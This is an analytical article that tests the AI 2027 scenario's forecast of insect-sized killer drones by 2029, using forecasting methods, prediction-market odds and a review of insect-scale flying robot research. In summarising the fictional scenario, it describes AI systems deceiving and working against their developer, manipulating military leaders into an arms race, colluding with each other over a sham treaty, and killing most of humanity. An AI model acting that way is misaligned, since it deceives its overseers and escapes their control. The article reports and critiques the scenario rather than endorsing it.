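# Insect-sized killer drones by 2029: testing detailed scenario forecasts of AI-enabled physical harm

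## What was forecast for 2029, and on what conditions?

A scenario forecast is a dated story of how the future might go, specific enough to compare with later events. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have published several, and a few name specific weapons and the years when armies will have them. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025. In its entry for 2029, the United States and China both have swarming insect-sized drones that "can poison human infantry before they are even noticed". They also have flocks of bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones, new interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept.

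The story contains no further detail about these tiny machines, such as their weight, range, price or number, and no soldier in it encounters one. In the next paragraph, the two countries agree to stop arming. The story's limited support for the line comes from the events that lead up to it.

*AI 2027* was the first major release from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Larsen founded an AI policy group, and Dean forecasts the production of AI chips. The team's biographies in the AI Futures Project's *About Us* list experience in AI, forecasting and policy, but none with small aircraft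 or weapons procurement.

They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the development of advanced AI, and on comments from more than 100 people. They finished the race ending first, in which nobody slows AI development and the 2029 drones appear. They then added a slowdown ending that branches from the same point, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

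### The chain of events behind the drones

The main actor is OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American AI developer is ahead. OpenBrain uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo's team express this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, where 1.5 means that a week of work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. It would be even higher if OpenBrain had more computing power for its experiments.

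In March 2027 this gives the company a superhuman coder, an AI that does the best human programmer's work faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. By August its AI can do the same for every kind of AI research, and by November it is vastly better at it than any human. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027.

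The drones in the scenario depend on human decisions as well as technology. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and stays a few months behind from then on. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. With China close behind, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which leads to the scenario's "race" ending. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

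In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American military leaders that China is using its own AI to build new drones, robots and missiles, and promises comparable weapons within a few months. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Each government then sets up special economic zones, where AI plans the work and officials waive the usual rules. Agent-5 directs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make consumer goods and others make weapons, but most of the capacity goes into expanding production. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month.

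The argument for that number is loose. Kokotajlo's team point to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks, and suppose that superintelligent managers could do the same faster. They add that a modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, so an economy of robots building robots might double in about that time, compared with about twenty years for the human economy. How startling a million a month would be depends on the kind of robot, which the story doesn't specify. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates the output for all of 2025 at about 16,000 humanoid robots but 16 million drones.

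The new weapons then appear in 2029, followed by a peace deal in which both countries hand control to a single shared AI. The deal is a sham, because the two national AIs have really made it with each other. In mid-2030 the shared AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the few survivors, but nothing in the text identifies these drones as the insect-sized ones.

So the drones appear between one and two years after superintelligence. In that time, people or AIs have to design them, set up factories, mass-produce them and deliver them to two armies. The story describes the build-up only in general terms, through the weapons that Agent-5 promises and the factories in the zones, and doesn't explain how anyone develops or builds these drones. A graphic on the site follows the same calendar and sorts technologies into science fiction, emerging and existing, which helps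 readers see how fast the imagined world is changing. The labels are coarse, though, because "existing" covers both a single laboratory prototype and a weapon that an army has by the million.

### How much confidence the forecasters had

The title has misled people about the date. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project said in an added note that 2027 had been its modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the board, and that its medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI. The median can be well after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and spread the other 65% thinly over later decades. Their modal year would be 2027, but they would think AGI more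 likely than not to arrive after 2028.

At the launch, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research done by AI moves faster than humans can control, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland's median for the first of the four milestones alone, the superhuman coder, was 2030. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

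Taken at face value, that means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least this quickly. The drones also require governments that choose to race, an arms build-up between the United States and China, and a superintelligence that chooses this weapon out of all the ones it could design. If each of those three conditions had a 50% chance, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of getting the drones by this route in 2029 would be 2.5%. One can argue for higher odds at each step, but the total must stay below the initial 20%.

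This makes the line's forecast conditional on an earlier event. Ordinary engineering might also produce insect-sized weapons without superintelligence, but nobody at the AI Futures Project argued that it would do so by 2029.

Kokotajlo's team call their forecast through 2026 substantially more grounded than what follows, because up to that point they were mostly extending straight trend lines. They think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. At the slowest pace, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2031, and the drones would follow in 2033 if the scenario's gap of one to two years between them held. The team say they start their tabletop exercise in April 2027 because it is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

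The strongest warning comes at October 2027, more than a year before the drones. From that point, the team are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The comparison is a good one, and it gives particular reason to doubt the drone forecast. A spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner and still have no idea what the next move will be. Forecasting that an army would have poisonous drones the size of insects is like predicting a specific move, so it is less certain than forecasting that superintelligence would give the army a large advantage.

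Kokotajlo's team say they included the line about drones because a story that only said the AI "finds a way" would have lost much of its value, and because being concrete forced them to notice things they would otherwise have skipped. That is a fair reason to write the line, but a weaker reason for anyone else to treat it as a prediction about drones, and the team say they are not particularly attached to this version of events. But they also say their goal is predictive accuracy, so a reader who checks the line against reality is doing what they asked for.

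### Small drones and slower futures in other scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published a similar idea ten months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, and that a lead of a couple of years might be enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. One way he imagined this happening was for millions or billions of mouse-sized autonomous drones to slip behind enemy lines and disable nuclear forces.

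Aschenbrenner's forecast involves far more drones than *AI 2027* and a harder target, but its drones would be easier to build because they are the size of a mouse rather than an insect. A mouse weighs around twenty grams and a honeybee about a tenth of a gram. Aschenbrenner also gave no year for the drones and wrote that they "could" do these things. He conceded that nobody knows the limits of science or the many frictions that might slow progress. If 2029 passes without any such weapon, *AI 2027* will have got the date wrong, but that won't contradict Aschenbrenner's forecast.

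Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* describes similar events to *AI 2027* on a similar timeline. The AI Futures Project lists it among the alternative scenarios that would have met its bar for a $2,500 prize. Clymer says the story is not a prediction. It shows one way a takeover could happen and should not be counted as independent evidence for the timeline.

Some scenarios are much slower. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lays out five core futures, which differ in whether automated research speeds AI up or progress levels off, and in whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. In the plateau future, developers run out of good training data, and AI agents keep making basic errors and losing track of long tasks. The first step toward the drones then never happens, because no AI becomes good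 enough to take over AI research. Coding agents, at least, have not stalled in this way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting their rise and quick takeover in early 2026.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a second large scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. All four original writers worked on it, together with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs while negotiators work out a longer arrangement, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

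Robots still transform the economy in this version. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment below the announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and would grow more if governments did not negotiate severe limits on robot production. A 200-fold increase over the decade is equivalent to doubling roughly every sixteen months. The announcement itself does not mention weapons of any kind.

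In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, between two and three years later than in *AI 2027*. If the gap between superintelligence and the new weapons stays the same, the drones move from 2029 to 2031 or 2032. These dates are extrapolated from two fictional scenarios, and the AI Futures Project has not issued them as a revised forecast, but its later work does point to a date after 2029.

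### Prototype, production, fielding and harm

"Insect-sized killer drones by 2029" can mean that a prototype exists by then, that factories mass-produce the drones, that armies have fielded them, or that they are killing people. People who argue about this forecast often have different meanings in mind.

A prototype is the easiest to establish. One team has to build one machine that works once, perhaps indoors and with a lot of help from equipment in the room. The wording still matters, because a video of a robot flying is not evidence that anyone has built one that can also find a person and harm them, which is much harder.

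Mass production means making the drones in quantity, at a price somebody will pay, with most units working. *AI 2027* clearly implies mass production, since a swarm takes many drones. Mass production would leave traces that a prototype does not, such as factories, parts orders and budget lines.

A fielded weapon is one that soldiers have, train with and can use outdoors in bad weather. Armies own plenty of equipment that never meets this standard. The 2029 entry also implies that the new weapons are fielded. In it, both countries are "bristling" with them, and each has built bird-sized hunters, which would make little sense if the weapons they hunt were still in the laboratory.

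The forecast is that the drones can cause harm, but they never do so in the story. A weapon can pass the first three tests and fail the harm test for decades. Governments have built thousands of hydrogen bombs and never used one in war. The stages don't always come in order, since an assassin needs only one working machine and no factory. How much damage a swarm would do also depends on the defences it meets. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin asks what would happen if the defenders in the story also had the powers of advanced AI. The forecast already includes one small defence, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones.

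## How can a line in a scenario be tested before its date arrives?

The drone line in *AI 2027* gives no weight, number or standard of proof, so two people could follow the news until January 1, 2030, and still disagree about whether it came true. Forecasters avoid this by writing resolution criteria, rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, before anyone makes a prediction. Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, puts this first among its principles.

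A usable version of the line might read:

> By December 31, 2029, will any country have fielded at least 1,000 flying robots that each weigh 5 grams or less, can fly outdoors for ten minutes without a wire or outside help, and can select and attack a person without human intervention? A statement by that country's government counts as evidence, and so do reports from two major news organisations that cite named officials or captured machines. The evidence must appear by the end of 2030.

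These numbers are judgement calls. Five grams, the weight of about fifty honeybees, is a generous limit for an insect-sized drone. A thousand drones is a small order for an army but far more than some people would require for a swarm. *Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand soldiers by the end...*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, sets the minimum at five drones acting together.

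The draft also adds the claim that the drones choose their own victims. The AI Futures Project never wrote this, although in the 2028 entry American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The draft leaves out the claim that soldiers don't notice the drones, because only an army's own trials could settle that.

Changing one criterion can change the answer. The heaviest beetles weigh tens of grams, so someone who wanted the forecast to count as correct could argue for a weight limit of 50 grams. Some versions of the Black Hornet, a scouting helicopter that soldiers already carry, weigh less than that. It is unarmed and a person directs it, but it would meet the criteria for size, flight time and numbers. Without the words about human intervention, a remotely piloted drone would count. If the draft said "built one" instead of "fielded at least 1,000", a single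 laboratory could meet that requirement.

Small details in the wording of a real forecasting question can determine whether an event counts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

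Loose wording can also spoil a forecast long before it resolves. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the institute's report misread a statistic from the same panel. The report presented it as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress, but panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be slow could still expect 20% of their fellow panelists to call it rapid.

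### Secret weapons

The rules on evidence matter as much as the rules on hardware, because militaries hide new weapons. The US Air Force had the F-117 stealth aircraft in service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. A question about whether the United States would have such an aircraft by 1985 would have wrongly resolved No if official acknowledgement had been the only accepted evidence.

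The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone to identify...* (2021) could resolve Yes only if someone with authority to speak on the matter stated that the military had used a drone autonomously in the attack. It used the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The question's notes mention a United Nations report of a lethal autonomous drone in Libya, the Turkish-made Kargu-2, but it was unclear whether a person had been controlling it at the time.

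For one scoring period in late 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd finished at 0% for Yes on a question that an administrator later voided. That was probably a sensible forecast of what the Pentagon would admit, rather than of what it could do.

Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* has looser rules, which accept credible reporting and provide for systems whose exact design is classified. Under looser rules, more secret weapons would count, but so would more rumours and boasts. A better solution is to ask separately whether the weapon existed by the end of 2029 and whether the public knew about it by then, and to keep the first question open for several years.

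### Current forecasts on nearby questions

The closest public questions cover only part of the drone line, and none is specifically about insect-sized machines. The most useful is Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous...* (2025), which concerns lethal AI weapons that operate without a person in the decision. Only 17 people had made a forecast. Their median was May 2031, and they put a quarter of their probability before late April 2029, which implies roughly a 30% chance by the end of 2029. America and China both belong to the G-20, so the question would resolve Yes if either fielded insect-sized drones that choose their own targets. Anyone who accepts the 30% therefore has to give the insect-sized version a lower chance.

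Another forecasting question is about "slaughterbots", a popular name for small drones that autonomously hunt people. Wombat, a Metaculus member, wrote *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, which has a deadline of 2035. The forecast was 68% in late 2024 and 80% in October 2025. *What happens when war gets automated?*, an article from Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on such risks, gives the forecast as 75% in 2026.

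The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Together, these imply about a 31% chance by 2035 for harm from any kind of AI, less than half the chance Metaculus members give to harm from slaughterbots alone. Some of the gap may come from the criteria, since slaughterbots could kill 50 people over many small incidents rather than in one event. The rest probably comes from differences between the two groups of forecasters.

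Manifold's *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?* covers both price and range. The drone must fly at least 20 kilometres, which would exclude almost anything the size of an insect. The table also includes Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal...* (2021) and three Metaculus questions about robot production and prices: *Will 1,000,000 unmanned ground vehicles be deployed by Russian or Ukrainian forces...*, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new...* and *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally...* (2024).

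| Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A G-20 country fields fully autonomous lethal weapons | Median May 2031 (2025) | Metaculus |
| Slaughterbots kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035 | 75% (2026) | Founders Pledge |
| Autonomous swarms kill over 1,000 soldiers by the end of the Russia–Ukraine war | 42% (September 2025) | Manifold |
| A fully autonomous military drone costs under $1,000 by 2028 | 66% | Manifold |
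| A generative AI system carries out a lethal strike on its own before 2027 | 11% | Manifold |
| The US signs a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 | 5% (October 2025) | Metaculus |
| Russia or Ukraine deploys a million ground robots in one year before 2031 | 30% (August 2026) | Metaculus |
| A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video sells for under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% (July 2026) | Metaculus |
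| Humanoid robots sold for housework before 2031 | 3.47 million (October 2025) | Metaculus |

The Manifold figures come from very small markets, where one confident trader can move the price a long way.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can estimate the odds of the scenario's line about drones by splitting it into steps and estimating the odds of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The figures here are illustrative.

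| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by the end of 2028 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Governments use it to develop weapons | 0.6 | 24% |
| The design for an insect-sized drone works | 0.3 | 7.2% |
| Factories mass-produce it | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| Armies field it, and the public knows, by the end of 2029 | 0.7 | 2.5% |

The rough example in the previous section also came to 2.5%, but that is a coincidence between two sets of made-up numbers.

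Many forecasters would consider the opening 0.4 far too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and AGI is an easier milestone than superintelligence. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A reader who trusts the panel might replace 0.4 with 0.05, which would reduce the product to about 0.3%.

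The panel's forecast of AI progress may be too slow, though. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The product would rise to only 6.3% if superintelligence by 2028 were certain, and to 8.4% if the design were certain to work. So people who agree about AI timelines can still disagree a good deal about the drones.

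The multiplication is a useful check because vivid detail tends to make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for it among professional forecasters at a conference. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any future with both the invasion and the break also counts as a future with the break. Readers of *AI 2027* may make the same mistake, because its chain of theft, committee votes and factory zones makes the drones feel like the natural next event.

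Breaking a claim into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave even odds on each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the odds on the fourth should rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

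The drone chain is open to the same objection. A working design looks unlikely given what laboratories can do today, but the 0.3 is supposed to be its probability in a world where superintelligence exists and governments have put it to work on weapons. Someone who takes that condition seriously might give the last three steps 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which would make the product for the whole chain about 11%. The multiplication is correct, but people find it hard to estimate the later steps as if the early ones had already happened.

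The chain also covers only one route to the drones, the one through superintelligence. Engineers might build them with help from less capable AI, or with no AI help at all. If the chance of that is 1% in the worlds without early superintelligence, it adds 0.6 percentage points, for a total of 3.1%. An estimate of whether the drones will exist should include every route, but a test of *AI 2027* should include only the route through superintelligence. It helps to compare either estimate with a reference class, a set of similar past forecasts whose outcomes are known.

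### Which observations should change the odds?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In terms of odds it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

Insect-scale robots are still weak in 2026, but this is only slight evidence against the drone line because the scenario puts the leap in hardware after superintelligence. Suppose weak robots in 2026 were 97% likely if the drone line is right and 99% likely if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98, and a forecaster who started at 2.5% moves to 2.45%.

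The same observation is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis that ordinary engineering will produce these weapons by 2029. If that hypothesis were true, the robots should already be strong, with only cost and reliability left to fix. If weak robots were 20% likely under it, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.2, and the odds of the hypothesis would fall by a factor of five.

The scenario's resistance to this evidence shouldn't count in its favour. Its earlier steps are a better test because they have their own dates. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the route in the table is ruled out a year before the deadline, however good the robots are. If it has arrived, the chance rises from 2.5% to 6.3%. The scenario also predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027, and if no company has one by the end of that year, superintelligence in 2028 becomes much less plausible.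 Someone who still expects the same events in the same order, only later, can adjust the dates by a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the predicted speed, but should fix the new dates before looking at the results.

Robot production could also distinguish between the hypotheses, but only if the test counts humanoid robots rather than drones. Drone production has already passed the scenario's rate of a million robots a month, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 works out to about 1.3 million a month. Humanoid production is far below that rate. The Metaculus forecast of 3.47 million humanoids sold for housework before 2031 equals less than four months of output at the scenario's rate.

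Production of a million humanoid robots a month in 2028 would shock almost everyone. If that rate were 80% likely with the scenario's drone prediction on course and 4% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 20, and a forecaster who gave the drone prediction a 2.5% chance should raise it to about 34% if production reached that rate. If production fell short, the 2.5% would drop to about 0.5% rather than zero, because factories could make tiny drones without making humanoids. A cheap general-purpose robot would be much weaker evidence, because Metaculus members already expect one by 2030.

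A forecaster choosing what to watch also has to consider how likely each event is, because a dramatic event that will almost certainly never happen makes a poor test. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) account for this with a measure called value of information, which reflects how much a forecaster expects to change their forecast, on average, once a question's answer is known. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

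Eight raters is a small sample, and extinction is a different subject from drones, but a simple version of the same idea can be applied to the numbers above. If an impressive insect robot in 2026 was 3% likely with the drone line right and 1% likely with it wrong, seeing one would have nearly tripled the 2.5% probability. But such a robot was so unlikely that checking for one was expected to move the forecast by only about 0.1 of a percentage point. Learning whether superintelligence arrives by the end of 2028 should move the same forecaster by about 3 points on average.

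### Scoring forecasts afterwards

The Brier score is the usual way to grade forecasts once their questions have resolved. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). The score for several questions is the average of their individual scores. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Two old Metaculus questions about drones are easy examples. The community gave a 15% chance to *Will someone in the U.S. be killed by a drone before 2018...*, which covered the period to the end of 2018. The answer was No, so the forecast scores 0.15², or 0.02. The community gave 38% to *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, which resolved No in January 2025, according to Founders Pledge. That forecast scores 0.14. Both forecasts favored No, and the more confident one got the lower, better score.

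Confident forecasts score badly when the outcome is a surprise. Epoch AI's review of a 2025 survey with 421 participants includes three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously. All three ratings went up. The scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, which average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The 30% forecast accounts for most of the total. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category.

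The same procedure won't work on *AI 2027*, because the AI Futures Project attached no probability to the drone line, so any score would depend on a number the reader supplied. Suppose no such drones exist at the end of 2029. If a reader had treated the story as a flat prediction and entered 100%, the line would score 1, the worst possible. If the reader had instead entered the 2.5% from the illustrative chain, it would score 0.0006, which is almost perfect.

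Other people have tried to supply the probabilities. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* splits the scenario into separate claims and takes bets on each. At one point traders gave 62% to the predicted shift in the mainstream view of AI and 9% to China nationalising its AI research. This is a good way to find out which parts of the scenario people believe, but a Brier score for those odds would measure the traders' accuracy, not the scenario's. A bet can also misstate the scenario. The market's claim about the fictional company's 2026 revenue is $45 billion, while the scenario's own table of key figures for that year has $35 billion.

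Even if the AI Futures Project did publish a probability for the drones, one outcome would be weak evidence of how good that probability was. A forecaster who gives 2.5% and one who gives 10% both expect a No, and a No would favour the first by a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. Telling them apart would require a long list of dated claims, each with its own probability.

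## What can insect-sized flying robots do today?

Several laboratories have built flying robots that weigh about as much as an insect. The best can hover, turn somersaults and land on a flower, but almost all depend on equipment in the room. Some need cameras and a desktop computer to stay upright, some need a wire for power, and many need both.

Engineers treat control and power as separate problems. A robot has sensing and computing autonomy if its own sensors and processor keep it stable, and power autonomy if it flies on energy it carries or collects. The swarms in *AI 2027* would need both, as well as a way to find people. Researchers usually reserve "insect-scale" for robots of about a gram or less, although a big beetle can weigh a few grams.

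### From the RoboBee to soft muscles

Robert Wood's group at Harvard University got a robotic fly off the ground in 2007, but it could only climb along guide wires. By 2013 the group's RoboBee, which weighed about 80 milligrams, could hover and follow simple paths. Cameras around the room tracked it, a computer calculated the corrections, and a thin wire carried power to the wings.

Ordinary electric motors work badly at this size because they perform worse as they shrink and lose a larger share of their output to friction. The RoboBee instead flaps its wings with piezoelectric strips, ceramics that bend under a voltage. Staying upright is just as hard, because a flapping robot without control usually rolls over soon after take-off, and the sensors needed to prevent this are heavy for a machine that weighs a fraction of a gram.

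In 2018 engineers at the University of Washington powered their 190-milligram RoboFly without a battery or cable by pointing a laser at a small solar cell on the robot, as ASME's *Insect-Sized Robot Takes Flight* describes. RoboFly could do little more than lift off.

A year later the Harvard group managed a proper flight powered only by light. *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle*, by Jafferis, Helbling and colleagues, describes a four-winged robot that weighed 259 milligrams with its solar cells and electronics. It flew under lamps about three times as bright as full sunlight, and the paper's time-lapse of one flight covers 0.3 seconds. Both actuators received the same signal, so the robot could not correct a tilt, and the team kept it upright by carefully balancing its parts before take-off. They estimated that it could carry about 70 milligrams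 more, which is less than a third of the weight of the sensors and processor that flew on an MIT robot seven years later.

Kevin Chen's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses soft artificial muscles to flap its robots' wings. Each muscle is a small cylinder of rubbery layers with electrodes between them. A voltage pulls the electrodes together, which squeezes the rubber and lengthens the cylinder. Alternating the voltage hundreds of times a second flaps the wing. MIT News' *Researchers introduce a new generation of tiny, agile drones* presents these muscles as a way for small craft to withstand collisions and work in cramped spaces.

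In early 2025 the group's 750-milligram robot hovered for 1,000 seconds, about a hundred times longer than earlier robots weighing less than a gram. The flight is good evidence that the wings and muscles last. Because a wire supplied the power, it doesn't show that the robot could carry enough energy to fly that long.

### Somersaults from a trained controller

Insect-scale robots had mostly flown smooth paths at less than 40 centimetres a second. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) replaced a hand-tuned controller, which didn't use the robot's full physical capability, with a neural network that imitates a much slower program.

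The slow program is a model predictive controller. It uses a mathematical model of the robot to simulate the next moments of flight, picks the commands that keep the robot closest to the planned path, and repeats the calculation as new measurements come in. It can plan a somersault because it accounts for how hard the wings can push. But it needs too much computation to run live on a robot that can tip over in a fraction of a second.

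So the team ran the slow program in advance and recorded its commands for many points along the path and inside a "tube" around it, the region where the robot should stay despite gusts and errors. Then they trained a network with just two layers of artificial neurons to give the same commands. The network takes a few microseconds per decision on an ordinary desktop processor.

With the new controller, the robot reached 197 centimetres a second, 447% faster than the previous best, and turned ten somersaults in 11 seconds. It also copied ins's saccades, in which the insect darts in a straight line, brakes hard and turns. It could still do this with a typical error of 4.6 centimetres in a wind of 160 centimetres a second (under six kilometres an hour), which is about the weakest breeze a person can feel on their face.

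The robot depended on external equipment throughout. Six cameras tracked seven reflective markers on it about 400 times a second, an external computer ran the network, and external amplifiers drove the wings through a wire. The team also planned every path beforehand, so the network only controlled how the robot followed it.

In MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot that can fly*, Sarah Bergbreiter, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who did not work on the project, was impressed that the robot kept flipping even as its power wire wrapped around it. She also noted the team's analysis that a similar but less precise controller might run on the limited computers an insect-scale robot can carry.

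The team based the robot on a recent design and got more than five times the speed, mainly by changing the software. This matters for the forecast because a more capable AI might find further gains of this kind in existing hardware. But software changes could not provide the extra lift or stored energy the robot would need to leave the laboratory.

### The robot that landed on a sunflower

In November 2026, Chen's group and colleagues at Cornell University published a paper on a robot that can stay in the air without the cameras. The robot weighs 1.29 grams, about as much as thirteen honeybees (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026, *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot*).

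The team worked out what a robot would need to land on a flower. It had to check its orientation at least 200 times a second and drift less than 5 centimetres in a flight of more than 10 seconds. Its lift-to-weight ratio, the maximum lift divided by the weight, had to be at least 1.3. A robot can fly at any ratio above 1, but it needs extra lift to manoeuvre. The electronics also had to use less than a tenth of the power, so that the robot might one day run on a battery.

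No existing robot of this kind could carry the necessary sensors, so the team built a bigger one. They made the muscles one and a half times as long, which raised the lift of each of the four wing units from 410 to 600 milligrams. The wings still beat 330 times a second. With everything on board, the robot's lift-to-weight ratio is 1.9.

The electronics weigh 244 milligrams, and four chips account for about half of that. A motion sensor measures rotation and acceleration. A range sensor measures height by timing pulses of light that bounce off the ground. The heaviest chip, at 90 milligrams, is an optical-flow sensor, a camera that measures how fast the ground moves past. The fourth chip, the processor, weighs only 7 milligrams.

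None of these sensors measures the robot's sideways position. The software estimates its sideways speed and adds it up over time, so small errors accumulate. During a 12-second hover 5 centimetres above the ground, the robot's position estimate drifted by 2 centimetres on average. Position errors were about 13% larger at a height of 10 centimetres, because the camera captures less detail from higher up. A drone crossing a field at head height would need another way to determine its position. The team say that reducing the drift further will take more sensors and better software.

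The paper describes three sets of flights. In all of them the robot used its own sensors, and its power came through a wire.

| Flights | Where the computing was done | Who chose the path | Length | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering, circles, figures of eight and trips between two points | Desktop computer | Programmed in advance | 7–12 seconds | 2.2–6.1 cm |
| Round obstacles to a sunflower | Desktop computer | A person with a joystick | 15–30 seconds | Cameras covered only part of the route |
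| Hovering and trips between two points | On the robot | Programmed in advance | 7–10 seconds | 2.2 cm |

The largest error, 6.1 centimetres, came on a circle only 18 centimetres across.

In the sunflower flight, shown in the photographs, the robot covered 1.2 metres in 30 seconds, an average of 4 centimetres a second, while a person steered it around the obstacles and down onto the flower. When it passed over a curved obstacle, its range sensor detected the surface rising underneath, and the robot automatically climbed to clear it. On a second run, with the obstacles closer together, the operator got it to the flower in 15 seconds. The robot's range sensor and camera both point down, so it relied on the operator to see what was in front of it.

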